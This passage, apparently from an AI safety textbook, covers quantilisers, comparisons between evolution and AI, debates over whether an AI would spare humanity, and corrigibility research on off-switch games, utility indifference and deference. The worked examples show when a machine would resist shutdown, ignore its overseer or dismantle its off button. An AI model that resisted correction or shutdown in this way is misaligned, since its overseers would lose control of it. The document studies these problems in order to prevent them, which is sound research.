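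A quantiliser also gives up performance. If the proxy's errors are standard normal, as in the earlier example, picking from the top 1% gives an average true value of 1.9, compared with 3.4 for the best of a million. If the errors have the heavy tail, the average is only about 0.2. The bound on disasters still holds in that case, so a system can be safe in this sense but of very little use.

The loss is greatest on tasks that people almost never manage. If the base solves a problem once in a billion attempts, a 1% quantiliser solves it at most once in ten million. To make success likely, q would have to be close to one in a billion, and the bound would then allow disaster every time unless disasters in the base were much rarer than that. Quantilisers therefore suit tasks on which the base succeeds far more often than it causes a disaster. Drawing up a very good hospital schedule is probably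 such a task, but finding a cure that no researcher would find by trial and error probably isn't.

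## Testing comparisons with evolution and other indifferent makers

How tightly designers should limit a system depends partly on what they expect a much stronger optimiser to be like. Nobody has yet observed an optimiser that outperforms people at practically everything, so people reason from things they have observed, such as natural selection, competition between firms, and the way humans treat other animals. Some of these comparisons support a definite conclusion, but others mostly affect how people feel about such optimisers.

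### A maker with nobody to argue with

In *An Alien God* (2007), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asked what sort of god natural selection would be if it were one. Foxes look well designed to catch rabbits, and rabbits look well designed to escape foxes, which would be odd if both had the same designer. No engineer would give a toaster one part to bring electricity to the coils and another to keep it away. Natural selection can produce both designs because each breeding population has its own process of selection. Genes that build better hunters spread among foxes, genes that build better runners spread among rabbits, and nothing coordinates the two processes.

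The lack of any coordinator also explains why there is so much suffering in nature. Ichneumon wasps paralyse caterpillars so that their larvae can eat them alive. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. Numbing the caterpillar would take the wasp little extra effort, and a quick death for the elephant wouldn't reduce the spread of its genes, since it has finished breeding. This argument would probably persuade a person, but in evolution, as Yudkowsky puts it, "There's no one to argue with." A gene spreads only if its effects lead to more copies of that gene, so selection doesn't favour one that only makes death more comfortable.

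Selection also can't plan. In the human eye, the nerves lie in front of the light-sensitive cells, which leaves a blind spot where they exit through the retina. An engineer would put the nerves behind the cells. But a mutation that turned the cells round without rerouting the nerves would produce a blind animal, however good the finished design might have been. Yet over millions of years this process produced eyes, wings and brains. Yudkowsky therefore likened it to Azathoth, the mindless god at the centre of everything in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories.

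The image was meant to correct the habit of predicting evolution's results as if a kindly spirit were looking after each species, which many people do even though they know evolution has no mind. Yudkowsky thinks they start with a design they would like, then look for a reason why it would help the genes. People can make the same mistake about any optimiser. A manager who is asked how the hospital's scheduling system will cut waiting times may think of evening clinics, because that is what he would do, and then explain why the system's goal favours them. He should instead ask which action would score highest, which might be keeping people off the list.

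### Which party is the AI?

People use evolution to make two different points about AI. Sometimes they compare humanity to the elephants, subject to a powerful optimiser whose goal takes no account of them, to argue that humans shouldn't expect mercy just because it would take little effort. At other times they compare developers to evolution, as Soares did when he cited contraception, to argue that a product may not share its maker's goal.

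Some of these arguments put the AI in evolution's position and others put it in the position of what evolution made, so a point that is true of one role may be false of the other. People can outwit natural selection because it is slow and has no foresight, and Yudkowsky is glad of it. They could not count on outwitting a superhuman optimiser, so in that respect the comparison with the elephants understates the danger. It overstates the danger in another respect, because an AI system can at least understand a plea for mercy, and some possible goals would lead it to act on one. When developers are in evolution's position, they can look ahead, examine what they have made, and train it again, which evolution could not do.

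An analyst can test any comparison of this kind with five questions:

1. What is the optimiser?
2. What is its goal?
3. How does it select one result over another?
4. What advantage does it have over the other party?
5. Where does the likeness end, and does the conclusion depend on anything past that point?

| Comparison | Optimiser | Goal | How it selects | Its advantage | Where the likeness ends |
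|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People as evolution's creatures | Natural selection | More copies of a gene | Differences in reproduction | Billions of years of trials | An AI can plan |
| Developers as evolution | Natural selection | More copies of a gene | Differences in reproduction | Small, since people can outwit it | Developers can inspect and retrain |
| Moloch | Competition | None, though it favours power | Rivals who give up less lose | No competitor can stop alone | Competitors may welcome a rule |
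| Shoggoth | Unclear | Not stated | Text prediction, then feedback | Not stated | The model learned from human writing |
| Gorilla problem | Humanity | Many aims, few about gorillas | Planning | Intelligence, tools and cooperation | Gorillas did not design people |

In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger Scott Alexander uses the name Moloch for competition that nobody controls. Suppose several hospitals compete for a contract that goes to whichever reports the shortest waits. One hospital rushes its consultations slightly and wins, so the others have to rush theirs. Every hospital then gives worse care, though none of them wanted to. The comparison is useful because it shows that optimisation can produce a bad result even when no participant has a bad goal. It is misleading if it suggests that a superhuman optimiser would behave like the hospitals, which would probably all be relieved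 if a regulator began checking the quality of care.

Discussing Moloch in a 2024 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that the argument depends on how uncompetitive goodness is and how well cleverer agents would coordinate. *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* (2025) adds a reason to doubt that one ruthless strategy would take over. When a species does very well, other species gain by specialising in ways to counter it, so its advantage shrinks and many species survive. Millidge compares this to politicians who band together against whoever is winning. This mechanism protects variety but not necessarily the things people value, since diverse ecosystems also contain many parasitic wasps.

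The shoggoth is another of Lovecraft's monsters, a vast shapeless servant whose kind rebelled against its makers. In a drawing that has circulated since 2022, a language model is a shoggoth holding up a small smiley-face mask. The monster stands for the network that has learned to predict text, and the mask for the later training that makes it polite. Researchers can test one claim in the picture, that the later training changes only the surface. But the picture doesn't identify a goal or an advantage over people, so no prediction about conflict follows from it. A network that has learned from an enormous amount of human writing may work very strangely inside, but it is much more closely connected to people than a creature from another world would be.

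Stuart Russell's gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019), is about power. The ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to humans too, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide, even though people mostly bear them no ill will. This comparison supports the claim that a less intelligent species can lose control of its future without anyone intending it. It is much weaker as a forecast about AI, because gorillas had no say in whether humans would exist or what humans would care about.

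The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer changes the comparison by supposing that ants had somehow been able to align humans with their interests, and asks how they could have done it. He is concerned with options that ants could not have imagined and that don't fit their concepts. For example, ants might have asked for plenty of food close to the nest, but they could not have said whether a sugar refinery next door would count, or a laboratory that kept the colony in a glass tank. People who choose a goal for a superhuman system have the same difficulty, though they at least know that they have it.

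### Does evolution resemble training?

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that developers can learn nothing from human evolution about whether to expect a "sharp left turn", a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour does not. People who predict one often point out that human abilities grew very quickly by evolutionary standards.

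Pope explains that take-off by the difference in speed between genetic change and learning. Selection adjusts a species' genes once a generation, but each brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a generation of 20 years. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies, but humans pass some of it on through culture. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what each generation learns reaches the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genes. On this account, the take-off happened because people stopped losing everything they had learned, not because their brains suddenly became much better at learning.

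Developers put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep the result, so they don't waste learning on the scale that evolution does. To repeat evolution's failure, Pope says, they would have to build a learner inside their training process whose goal left out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the process around it, and let it run without supervision. He compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and says other carmakers can learn nothing from it except not to do the same.

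Pope also disagrees with people who treat contraception as a case of misgeneralisation. Pope argues that each person learns afresh from her own experiences, so a prehistoric hunter and a modern office worker come from two separate training runs, not from one mind trained on the savannah and then released into a city. Pope thinks what people learn within their own lifetimes is a much better guide to how an AI's values will form.

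This objection considerably weakens the usual argument, but Pope goes too far in concluding that evolution provides no evidence. If people everywhere had worked deliberately to spread their genes, we would surely have taken that as a sign that a strong selection process tends to pass on its goal. Since that result would have been reassuring, the actual one should be at least slightly worrying. Critics add that the point about "separate training runs" offers little comfort. If a person's values depend so heavily on the details of her upbringing, a model's values may depend just as heavily on the details of its training, which change with every new model.

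In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), Jan Kulveit disputes the biology. Before humans existed, animals already had many ways to pass on what they had learned or built, including imitation, teaching, and beaver dams that the next generation inherits. In the parts of the monkey cortex that researchers examined, about 10% of neurons fire both when the monkey acts and when it watches another do the same thing, which looks like a lot of neural capacity devoted to copying. If passing on knowledge was all it took, it is odd that no other species advanced as humans did.

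Kulveit thinks that culture may instead have begun a second evolutionary search, in which ideas rather than genes compete and spread. He also imagines a world where repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives an ancestor a 50% advantage in fitness. Her species could have long had ample capacity to pass on knowledge, yet advanced rapidly only after somebody found the string. If something like this happened, sudden jumps would be more likely, including in AI. He doesn't claim that it did, but he thinks nobody understands the human case well enough to rule it out. He is equally sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about sudden jumps from human evolution.

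Commenters on Kulveit's essay question whether humans have failed by evolution's standard. There are about 8 billion people and 100,000 to 300,000 chimpanzees, so humans outnumber chimpanzees by at least 25,000 to one despite contraception. Others answer that birth rates in industrial countries are below replacement, that selection acts on genes rather than species, and that calling evolution's tendency a "goal" is only a manner of speaking. The population figures do show that a product can ignore its maker's goal and still serve it well for a long time, but people have had reliable contraception for only a few generations, which is too short a time to show whether this will continue.

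The comparison with evolution still shows that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that care about other things, since this has happened at least once. But it is a single case, and evolution differed from training in several important ways, so we can't use it to estimate how likely training is to do the same.

### "Deep atheism" and the wish for control

In *Deep Atheism and AI Risk* (2024), Carlsmith calls the attitude behind the alien-god image "deep atheism". A shallow atheist, in his terms, doesn't believe in a benevolent God, while a deep atheist also refuses to trust nature, or intelligence on its own, to produce anything good. His main example of a deep atheist is Yudkowsky.

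Part of the reasoning is about probabilities before any evidence is considered. If goodness requires a particular arrangement of things, like a sandcastle, then a randomly shaken box of sand is unlikely to be good. It won't be evil either, just indifferent. Carlsmith notes that this depends on the definition of goodness, since nearly every box of sand counts as good if goodness is only the absence of suffering. He also stresses that evidence can quickly overturn these initial probabilities. Most arrangements of atoms are not cars, but a glance is enough to establish that there is a car outside. Similarly, indifference is a reasonable first guess about an unknown mind, but an analyst who knows how developers trained a system has evidence that can change that guess.

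In a footnote, Carlsmith questions one of the experiments Yudkowsky has used to make his case. Some biologists once expected predators to evolve restraint in breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. The biologist Michael Wade tested selection between groups by breeding flour beetles, repeatedly choosing the smallest groups in one line and the largest in another. According to Yudkowsky, the beetles in the small groups ate eggs and larvae, especially female larvae, instead of breeding less. Carlsmith could not find this result in the paper Yudkowsky cites. Its chart seems to show that adults from the small groups ate eggs and larvae less often than the unselected beetles did, and it has nothing about female larvae. He acknowledges that the finding may be in another paper.

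*The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds of selection the groups averaged 178 beetles in one line and 20 in the other. That result is not in question, but Yudkowsky's point was about how the small groups stayed small, which Carlsmith couldn't confirm. An analyst should leave the example out until somebody finds the source, and use the wasps and elephants to make the same point.

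Carlsmith shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, including the concern about AI. But in the next essay of the series, he worries that people who distrust nature, competition and other minds will conclude that they should control everything themselves. Alexander's answer to Moloch is to install "a Gardener over the entire universe" who optimises for human values, although he admits that central control risks another Stalin. Yudkowsky has said that saving humanity requires somebody to use AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the world's advanced AI chips, though he says he doesn't advocate doing this.

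In the simplest version of this view, an agent is just a goal and some power. Wanting to control everything is then normal for any clever agent, and the only thing wrong with the paperclip maximiser is its goal. Carlsmith points out that people who condemn the machine as greedy and domineering may find that the description fits their own plans. He thinks this view leaves out what history has taught people about those who seek total power, and the traditions of pluralism, individual rights, and checks and balances that grew partly out of those lessons.

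The worry gives planners a useful check. Before they accept "we must take control, because nobody else's goals can be trusted", they can ask whether they would accept it from a rival government equally sure of its own good intentions. If not, the argument relies on a premise about their own trustworthiness, which needs evidence. The worry doesn't show that the distrust is mistaken, since a strong precaution might be necessary even if bad people could use the same argument.

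### From indifference to ruin

Some optimists accept that a superintelligence might be indifferent to people but think it would leave them alone, because the solar system is so large. Earth's radius, r, is about 6,400 kilometres, and its distance from the Sun, d, is about 150 million kilometres. The planet blocks a disc with an area of πr² out of a sphere with an area of 4πd², so the share of the Sun's output that falls on Earth is

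πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. A machine that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap for Earth and lose almost nothing.

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), replies that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he can afford to. He would have to want to spend it that way. This fully answers the argument from size, because the small size of a sacrifice makes kindness easy for an agent that cares at all but gives an indifferent agent no reason to be kind.

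Others hope that people could keep their sunlight by trading, since two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky answers that this compares trading with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking the other side's land. After cars arrived, some horses could not earn the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to the glue factory. People could keep Earth's sunlight by trade only if they used it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same sunlight itself.

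The argument so far assumes that the machine has a use for all the energy it can get. An optimiser whose goal needs only a few gigawatts might take those and stop. Yudkowsky gives two main reasons not to rely on this. First, a company whose AI escaped to the woods and ran on one solar panel would regard that AI as a failure and build another. Second, if training produces a goal with many parts, at least one of them is likely to be open-ended, meaning that more energy would always further it. If a goal has, say, a hundred independent parts and each has a 3% chance of being open-ended, there is a 95% chance that at least one is.

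Indifference leads to ruin only if the system's goals require more than it can get without harming people, and taking the rest is possible and worthwhile by those goals. In that case, people need the system to care about them at least a little, and the remaining dispute is whether a little would be enough.

### Would slight concern be enough?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thinks it might. He puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and says society should try hard to avoid a takeover. But he objects to the confident claim that AI would care so little about people that it would kill them for a trivial gain.

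Christiano defines "kindness" as the share of its resources that an agent would use to help weak agents get what they want. He thinks humans would collectively spend well over a millionth of theirs on this. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, so it is strange to be confident that AI will be a million times less kind. Nothing directed evolution towards kindness to powerless strangers, whereas developers train AI to imitate people and treat them well. There is also hardly any pressure against such small amounts of kindness. If an AI's preferences have many different parts, each part is another chance for them to include some kindness. The same reasoning implies that at least one open-ended desire is likely, so anyone who accepts it in that case should accept it for kindness too.

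The amounts involved are very small. The table gives some of them as fractions of the Sun's total output, assuming a human body runs on 100 watts.

| Use | Fraction of the Sun's output |
|---|---|
| Running the bodies of 8 billion people | 2 in a million billion |
| One trillionth of the output | 1 in a trillion |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 450 in a trillion |
| One millionth of the output | 1,000,000 in a trillion |

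A millionth of the Sun's output is more than 2,000 times the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a system that gave people that much could leave Earth's sunlight alone. A trillionth could keep everyone alive, but it could not provide Earth with normal daylight unless the system also gave people a trillionth of the output of several hundred other stars.

A small weight in a system's goal may not produce an equally small share of its resources. Suppose a system gives human welfare a weight of one millionth and the remaining weight to another aim, then divides a fixed stock of resources between them. People's share depends on how the value of each aim grows as it receives more resources.

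| How value grows with resources | Share that people get |
|---|---|
| In proportion | None |
| As the square root | About one trillionth |
| As the logarithm | One millionth |

As with wrong weights, the result depends on diminishing returns. Slight concern protects people only if the first few units of resources spent on them count for much more than later ones. Christiano defines kindness as a share of resources, so his argument works only if the concern takes roughly this form.

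Soares concedes that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to people's preferences in exactly the right way, people might well enjoy a good future. He doubts that an AI's concern for people would take the right form. For example, it might grant every wish, and only the most careful people would survive what they wished for. He also doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He suspects that if we met a young alien species, we would teach it about friendship rather than give it what it wanted.

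*Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?* (2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives more examples. An AI that cared a little about humans could hold humanity for ever to the values of the 2020s, or count every animal as a person and build a paradise for nematode worms. One preference can also distort another. People who love nature would still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might want to change them first.

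Yudkowsky replies, in Christiano's summary, that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as the need to trade favours and the use of empathy to understand other people, and that machines would not share them. Christiano answers that a long list makes kindness in other minds more likely. If ten separate causes each added some kindness to humans, other minds will probably have causes of their own, and it would be surprising if none of them had any effect. He grants that a system trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious handicap would eventually lose it.

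Christiano has the stronger argument in this last exchange, because calling kindness an accident doesn't show that it is rare. Soares's objection is harder to answer, since he accepts that the AI cares and questions what it cares about. Its weakness is that most of the examples involve a crude idea of helping people. A system that learned about people from their own writing would understand that the idea is crude, though it might still act on it. People protect some gorillas in parks but have turned much of the surrounding forest into farms, which shows that slight concern can be real and still fall well short of what the animals would choose.

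The two sides are closer than they sound. Soares said he had not tried to work out his confidence and wasn't sure it would go above 90%, while Christiano put the chance of billions dying at 50%. Christiano's figure also partly covers deaths that don't result from indifference, such as those caused by wars during a takeover, or by systems that care about people but fail to agree among themselves to spare them.

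## Judging whether human correction will still work

People could accept much more doubt about whether a system will care for them if they knew they could stop it when it went wrong. But most goals give a capable system a reason to keep running. Designers therefore want deference, meaning that a system lets people stop or correct it even when its own estimate favours continuing. They can make the system unsure of what people want, which gives it a reason to ask, or build deference in directly. Either way, someone still has to notice that the system needs correcting.

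### A machine that has a reason to ask

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a machine that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. When it is considering an action, it can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her what it intends and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.6 to the action being worth 10 to her and 0.4 to its being worth −8, while switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average. If she always decides correctly, she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average. Waiting is better because she has information that the machine lacks.

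Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem about free information. But her decision has to depend on what the action is worth. If lightning hit the switch at random, waiting would only mix the results of acting and switching off, and a mixture can't be better than the better of the two.

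Real people make mistakes. If she decides wrongly 10% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 8, or about 5.1. More generally, let p be the machine's probability that the action is good, G the gain if it is, L the loss if it isn't, and e the person's error rate. Waiting then beats acting if

e < (1 − p)L / [pG + (1 − p)L]

The table keeps the same gain and loss and changes only the machine's confidence.

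| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, person never errs | Waiting, person errs 10% of the time | Error rate at which the machine stops waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 8% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 | 0.8% |

The machine defers less as it becomes more confident. In the bottom row, it expects the person to veto about one good action in ten and to save it from a bad one less than once in a hundred times. A completely certain machine will reliably defer only to a person who never makes mistakes.

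Sometimes this is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. They also work out the case where the machine's belief about the action's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and the person errs more often when little is at stake:

advantage of waiting = σ² × S − |μ| × C

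Here S is how quickly her chance of approving rises, on average, as the action gets better, and C is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait for her when it is less sure of the action's value and when she is better at telling good actions from bad. If her approval doesn't rise with the action's value, S is zero and the machine has no reason to ask her. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

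The designers can't simply make the machine as unsure as possible. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger incentive to ask the human but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Doubt about the wrong things

The game assumes that the machine is right about what each action could be worth, even if it is unsure which action is best. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. In its example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person values, and a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has put a plus sign where a minus should be, in which case the machine believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

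The faulty machine is still unsure what the person values, but it values the risky action at either 2 or 54, and both are more than the alternative's value of 1. It therefore takes the risky action whatever she tells it, even if she instructs it to shut down. In 5% of cases the machine is faulty and the risky action is actually worth −50, which lowers the average value by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so she can't make up that loss however well she gives her instructions.

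Carey points out that people want an off switch for when their other precautions have failed. A machine that defers only if its designers have described the possibilities correctly may therefore refuse to stop in exactly those cases.

The "fully updated deference" argument concerns what happens as the machine learns. Suppose it thinks that people have one of three goals, each equally likely. Acting now on a compromise between the three would score 40 out of 100, while letting people switch it off and act by themselves would score 50, so deferring is the better of these two options. But if it stayed on, watched people until it knew which goal was theirs, and then pursued that goal, it would score 90. It therefore has a reason to resist shutdown now, and once it has finished learning, it will no longer have the uncertainty that gave it a reason to defer.

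*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) describes an argument the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made in reply to Stuart Russell's research group, which favours machines that are unsure of human preferences. It imagines a machine that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't quite sure what that colour is. The machine has good reason to ask people about colours, but their answers will never make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

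Defenders of the approach reply that if the machine's list of goals includes the real one, people would be better off letting it continue, since 90 is more than 50. Its resistance does harm only if the real goal is missing from the list, which is Carey's problem again. They are right, but this means designers still have to get the machine's learning process right, even if the machine is uncertain. Uncertainty seems most useful as a temporary measure, while the machine still has much to learn from people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that in their game, the person is the machine's only source of information about her preferences. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide.

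### When listening isn't worth it to the machine

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why an uncertain machine might not defer. It may not value what it would learn, or it may not expect to learn the truth.

Good's theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to bad outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them may avoid information because it could be misleading. An extreme case is a machine that judges each option only by its worst result. In the first example, acting could yield −8, and waiting could too if the person wrongly approves. The machine therefore switches itself off, even though waiting would be worth 5.1 on average.

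Updating correctly is also very hard to compute, so a real machine could only approximate it. Neth argues that a sensible machine would allow that its own updating might go wrong, and that Good's theorem doesn't cover a machine with any such doubt. Refusing free information would then be rational in some situations.

His second reason applies even to a perfect reasoner. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If he asks and her answer is always correct, asking is worth 0.9 × 45, or 40.5. But if the chance that her answer misleads him is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. The general condition above gives the same figure, with p = 0.9, G = 45 and L = 5. Alice might mislead him because the line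 is bad, because she is lying, or because she doesn't know what she wants.

A machine can value information about people's wishes and still not let them decide. Rob, for example, could listen to Alice and then ignore her. If there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, doing as she says is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then deciding for himself is worth exactly 40, because he would book no matter what she said.

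One could object that Rob is right not to defer if Alice's refusals are usually mistakes. Neth replies that this depends on whether Rob's initial beliefs are reasonable. The approach appealed to designers because they can't write down exactly what people want, but writing down the correct initial beliefs about what people want is presumably just as hard. Neth also thinks people mislead each other about their preferences too often for anyone to assume that failures of deference would be rare.

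Neth does not show that such machines would usually refuse to stop, and higher stakes can make a machine more willing to wait for a person's decision. If a machine was 99% confident but put the loss from being wrong at 10,000 instead of 8, it would wait for a person who was wrong up to 91% of the time. But this depends on the machine recognising how large the loss would be, and a machine with a mistaken goal may not.

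### Making the button work whatever the machine believes

Nobody has to persuade a game-playing program such as MuZero to stop. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley contrasts it with a powerful agent that knows people could shut it down and can interfere with their attempts. Whether that agent shuts down depends on what it wants as well as on what they want. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have an incentive by default to resist. Their criteria are roughly these:

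- The system shuts down when people press the button.
- It does not try to stop them from pressing it.
- It does not press the button itself or get people to press it.
- Any system that it builds also obeys the button.
- If nobody presses the button, it pursues its ordinary goal as usual.

Each criterion is easy to satisfy alone, and an inert object such as a brick meets the first four. Adding the fifth makes the problem hard, because an agent that pursues its ordinary goal well will tend to have an incentive to influence whether anyone presses the button.

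*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) distinguishes approaches by where they place the switch. It is part of the game that machines unsure of human preferences play with people, and part of the utility function of corrigible machines. A third approach, safe interruptibility, changes the learning rule so that interruptions during training don't affect which policy the system eventually learns. This prevents the system from learning bad habits from interruptions, but it doesn't ensure that a system that understands the switch will leave it alone.

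Designers could instead hard-code the machine to shut down on command, whatever it believes. Carey shows that this works in his example as long as the machine can't avoid the situation where the button works. The person orders the safe action first, and if the machine ignores her, she shuts it down. She gets 1 from a working machine and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If the faulty machine can avoid the button, it does, and her average becomes negative again.

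The designers might therefore reward the machine for shutting down. If the reward is too large, the machine shuts down even when it is working properly. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a more careful scheme, in which the machine should have an incentive to preserve the switch but none to prevent or cause a press. In the simplest version, the reward for shutting down equals what the machine would have expected from carrying on. A machine that expects 6 from its work gets 6 for stopping, so it gains nothing by resisting.

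Carey found that this balance is easily upset. If avoiding the button would leave the machine even slightly worse off, it accepts shutdown. If it could gain 0.1 by using the button's parts for something else, it would take the button apart, since it otherwise expects 6 in either case. After examining several proposals of this kind, Soares and his co-authors concluded that none yet met all their criteria.

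### Preferences with deliberate gaps

*The shutdown problem* proves three theorems about why the difficulty persists. Agents that meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause a press of the shutdown button, even when they must sacrifice something to do so, and more patient agents will sacrifice more. Thornley proposes dropping one of these conditions, completeness, which rules out gaps in an agent's preferences.

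His agent prefers one outcome to another only if it runs for the same length of time in both. Suppose people are equally likely to shut down the hospital's scheduling system on Friday, after it has arranged treatment for 20 patients, or on Monday, after it has arranged treatment for 50. The system could block Friday's shutdown, but because of the effort, it would arrange treatment for two fewer patients by either date.

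| | Shutdown on Friday | Shutdown on Monday | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 20 patients | 50 patients | 35 |
| Blocks Friday's shutdown | 18 patients (never happens) | 48 patients | 48 |

An ordinary maximiser expects 35 if it leaves the shutdown button alone and 48 if it blocks the button, so it blocks it. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for each shutdown day. Blocking is worse for a Friday shutdown, with 18 against 20, and for a Monday shutdown, with 48 against 50. The agent also sees no advantage in moving the shutdown from Friday to Monday, so it leaves the button alone.

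Exact indifference would not have the same effect. If the system were indifferent between 20 patients by Friday and 50 by Monday, it would prefer 51 by Monday to 20 by Friday, and so have a reason to aim for Monday. A gap in its preferences would remain after this small improvement, just as adding £100 to the Paris salary didn't settle the choice between Paris and Rome. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* mentions related work by Sami Petersen on incomplete preferences, intended to complement Thornley's.

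The protection works only if interfering with the button leaves the system less able to do its task. If taking the button apart let the system treat one extra patient by either date, it would prefer to do so on both comparisons, as in Carey's example. In practice, interfering with a well-guarded button will usually take some effort, so this seems a smaller weakness than the one in utility indifference. A more serious doubt is whether training can reliably produce an agent with these preferences, since the argument covers only how such an agent would behave.

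### Putting deference first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, begins by showing that no single reward function will make an agent that maximises its discounted total reward meet all the criteria in every environment of a certain kind. In these environments, the agent can shut itself down for a reward of 0, tamper with its reward to fix it at more than twice the normal maximum, and enter states that people consider catastrophic but that earn it a positive reward.

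Nayebi therefore gives the agent five separate goals, in decreasing order of weight: wait for approval, keep the switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible changes, and do its task. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough that success at the less important goals can't compensate for failing to wait.

For example, if task results range from −10 to 10 and any irreversible action loses at least half a point on the scale for irreversible changes, the weights 74, 50, 42, 41 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval instead of waiting loses 2 × 74 = 148 points. It could gain at most 2 × 42 + 41 + 2 × 10 = 145 points from truthfulness, reversibility and the task, so it waits.

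In a single decision, this agent's best policy is always to wait, however often the person errs. This is a big improvement on the off-switch game, where the 99% confident machine stopped waiting once the person's error rate reached 0.8%. But the result now depends entirely on the person. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the criteria and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he has to assume that people switch the agent off whenever they expect its action to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown is harmless. The second assumption is reasonable for a scheduling system but not for a ventilator.

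He also allows for agents that have learned the goals imperfectly. Suppose the agent uses the weights above, its total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, and its plan is within 0.01 of the best. The chance of a violation in one decision is then at most 12%. Multiplying the four safety weights by ten lowers this limit to 0.06%, if the errors don't grow too. But the error has to be this small in every possible situation, and an optimiser tends to find the situations where it is largest.

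The extension to many rounds is much weaker than it appears, because it covers only agents that value a reward one round away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. Its conditions require each safety margin to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where γ is the discount rate. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times that weight, so γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8 and γ below 1/9. For agents this impatient, the theorem's limit on the chance of failure is also at least 400 million times larger over ten rounds than over one, so it is uninformative unless the errors are extremely small. The design may still work for patient agents, because each safety goal scores only the current step, but the theorem doesn't establish this.

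The same paper covers systems the agent creates, as long as they inherit its five goals. If an attacker might have rewritten those goals, no general method can decide whether the agent will ever misbehave. But Nayebi shows that inspectors can efficiently check an agent over a limited number of steps, so they could repeat the check at intervals.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

All these designs rely on somebody knowing when to press the button, and that person may be far less capable than the system at the task. She may still manage, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Factorising the product of two large primes can take a computer years, but anyone can multiply the factors to confirm the result. Similarly, a nurse could quickly check that a schedule never double-books a surgeon, even if she could never have drawn up such a good one.

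Scalable oversight covers methods that try to extend this advantage, usually by giving the overseer help from other AI systems. One method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. Two capable systems defend opposite answers until their disagreement comes down to something a human judge can check. If they disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps, they can compare their results at the halfway point to see whether they first disagree in the first half or the second, then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the judge has to check only about one step, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million.

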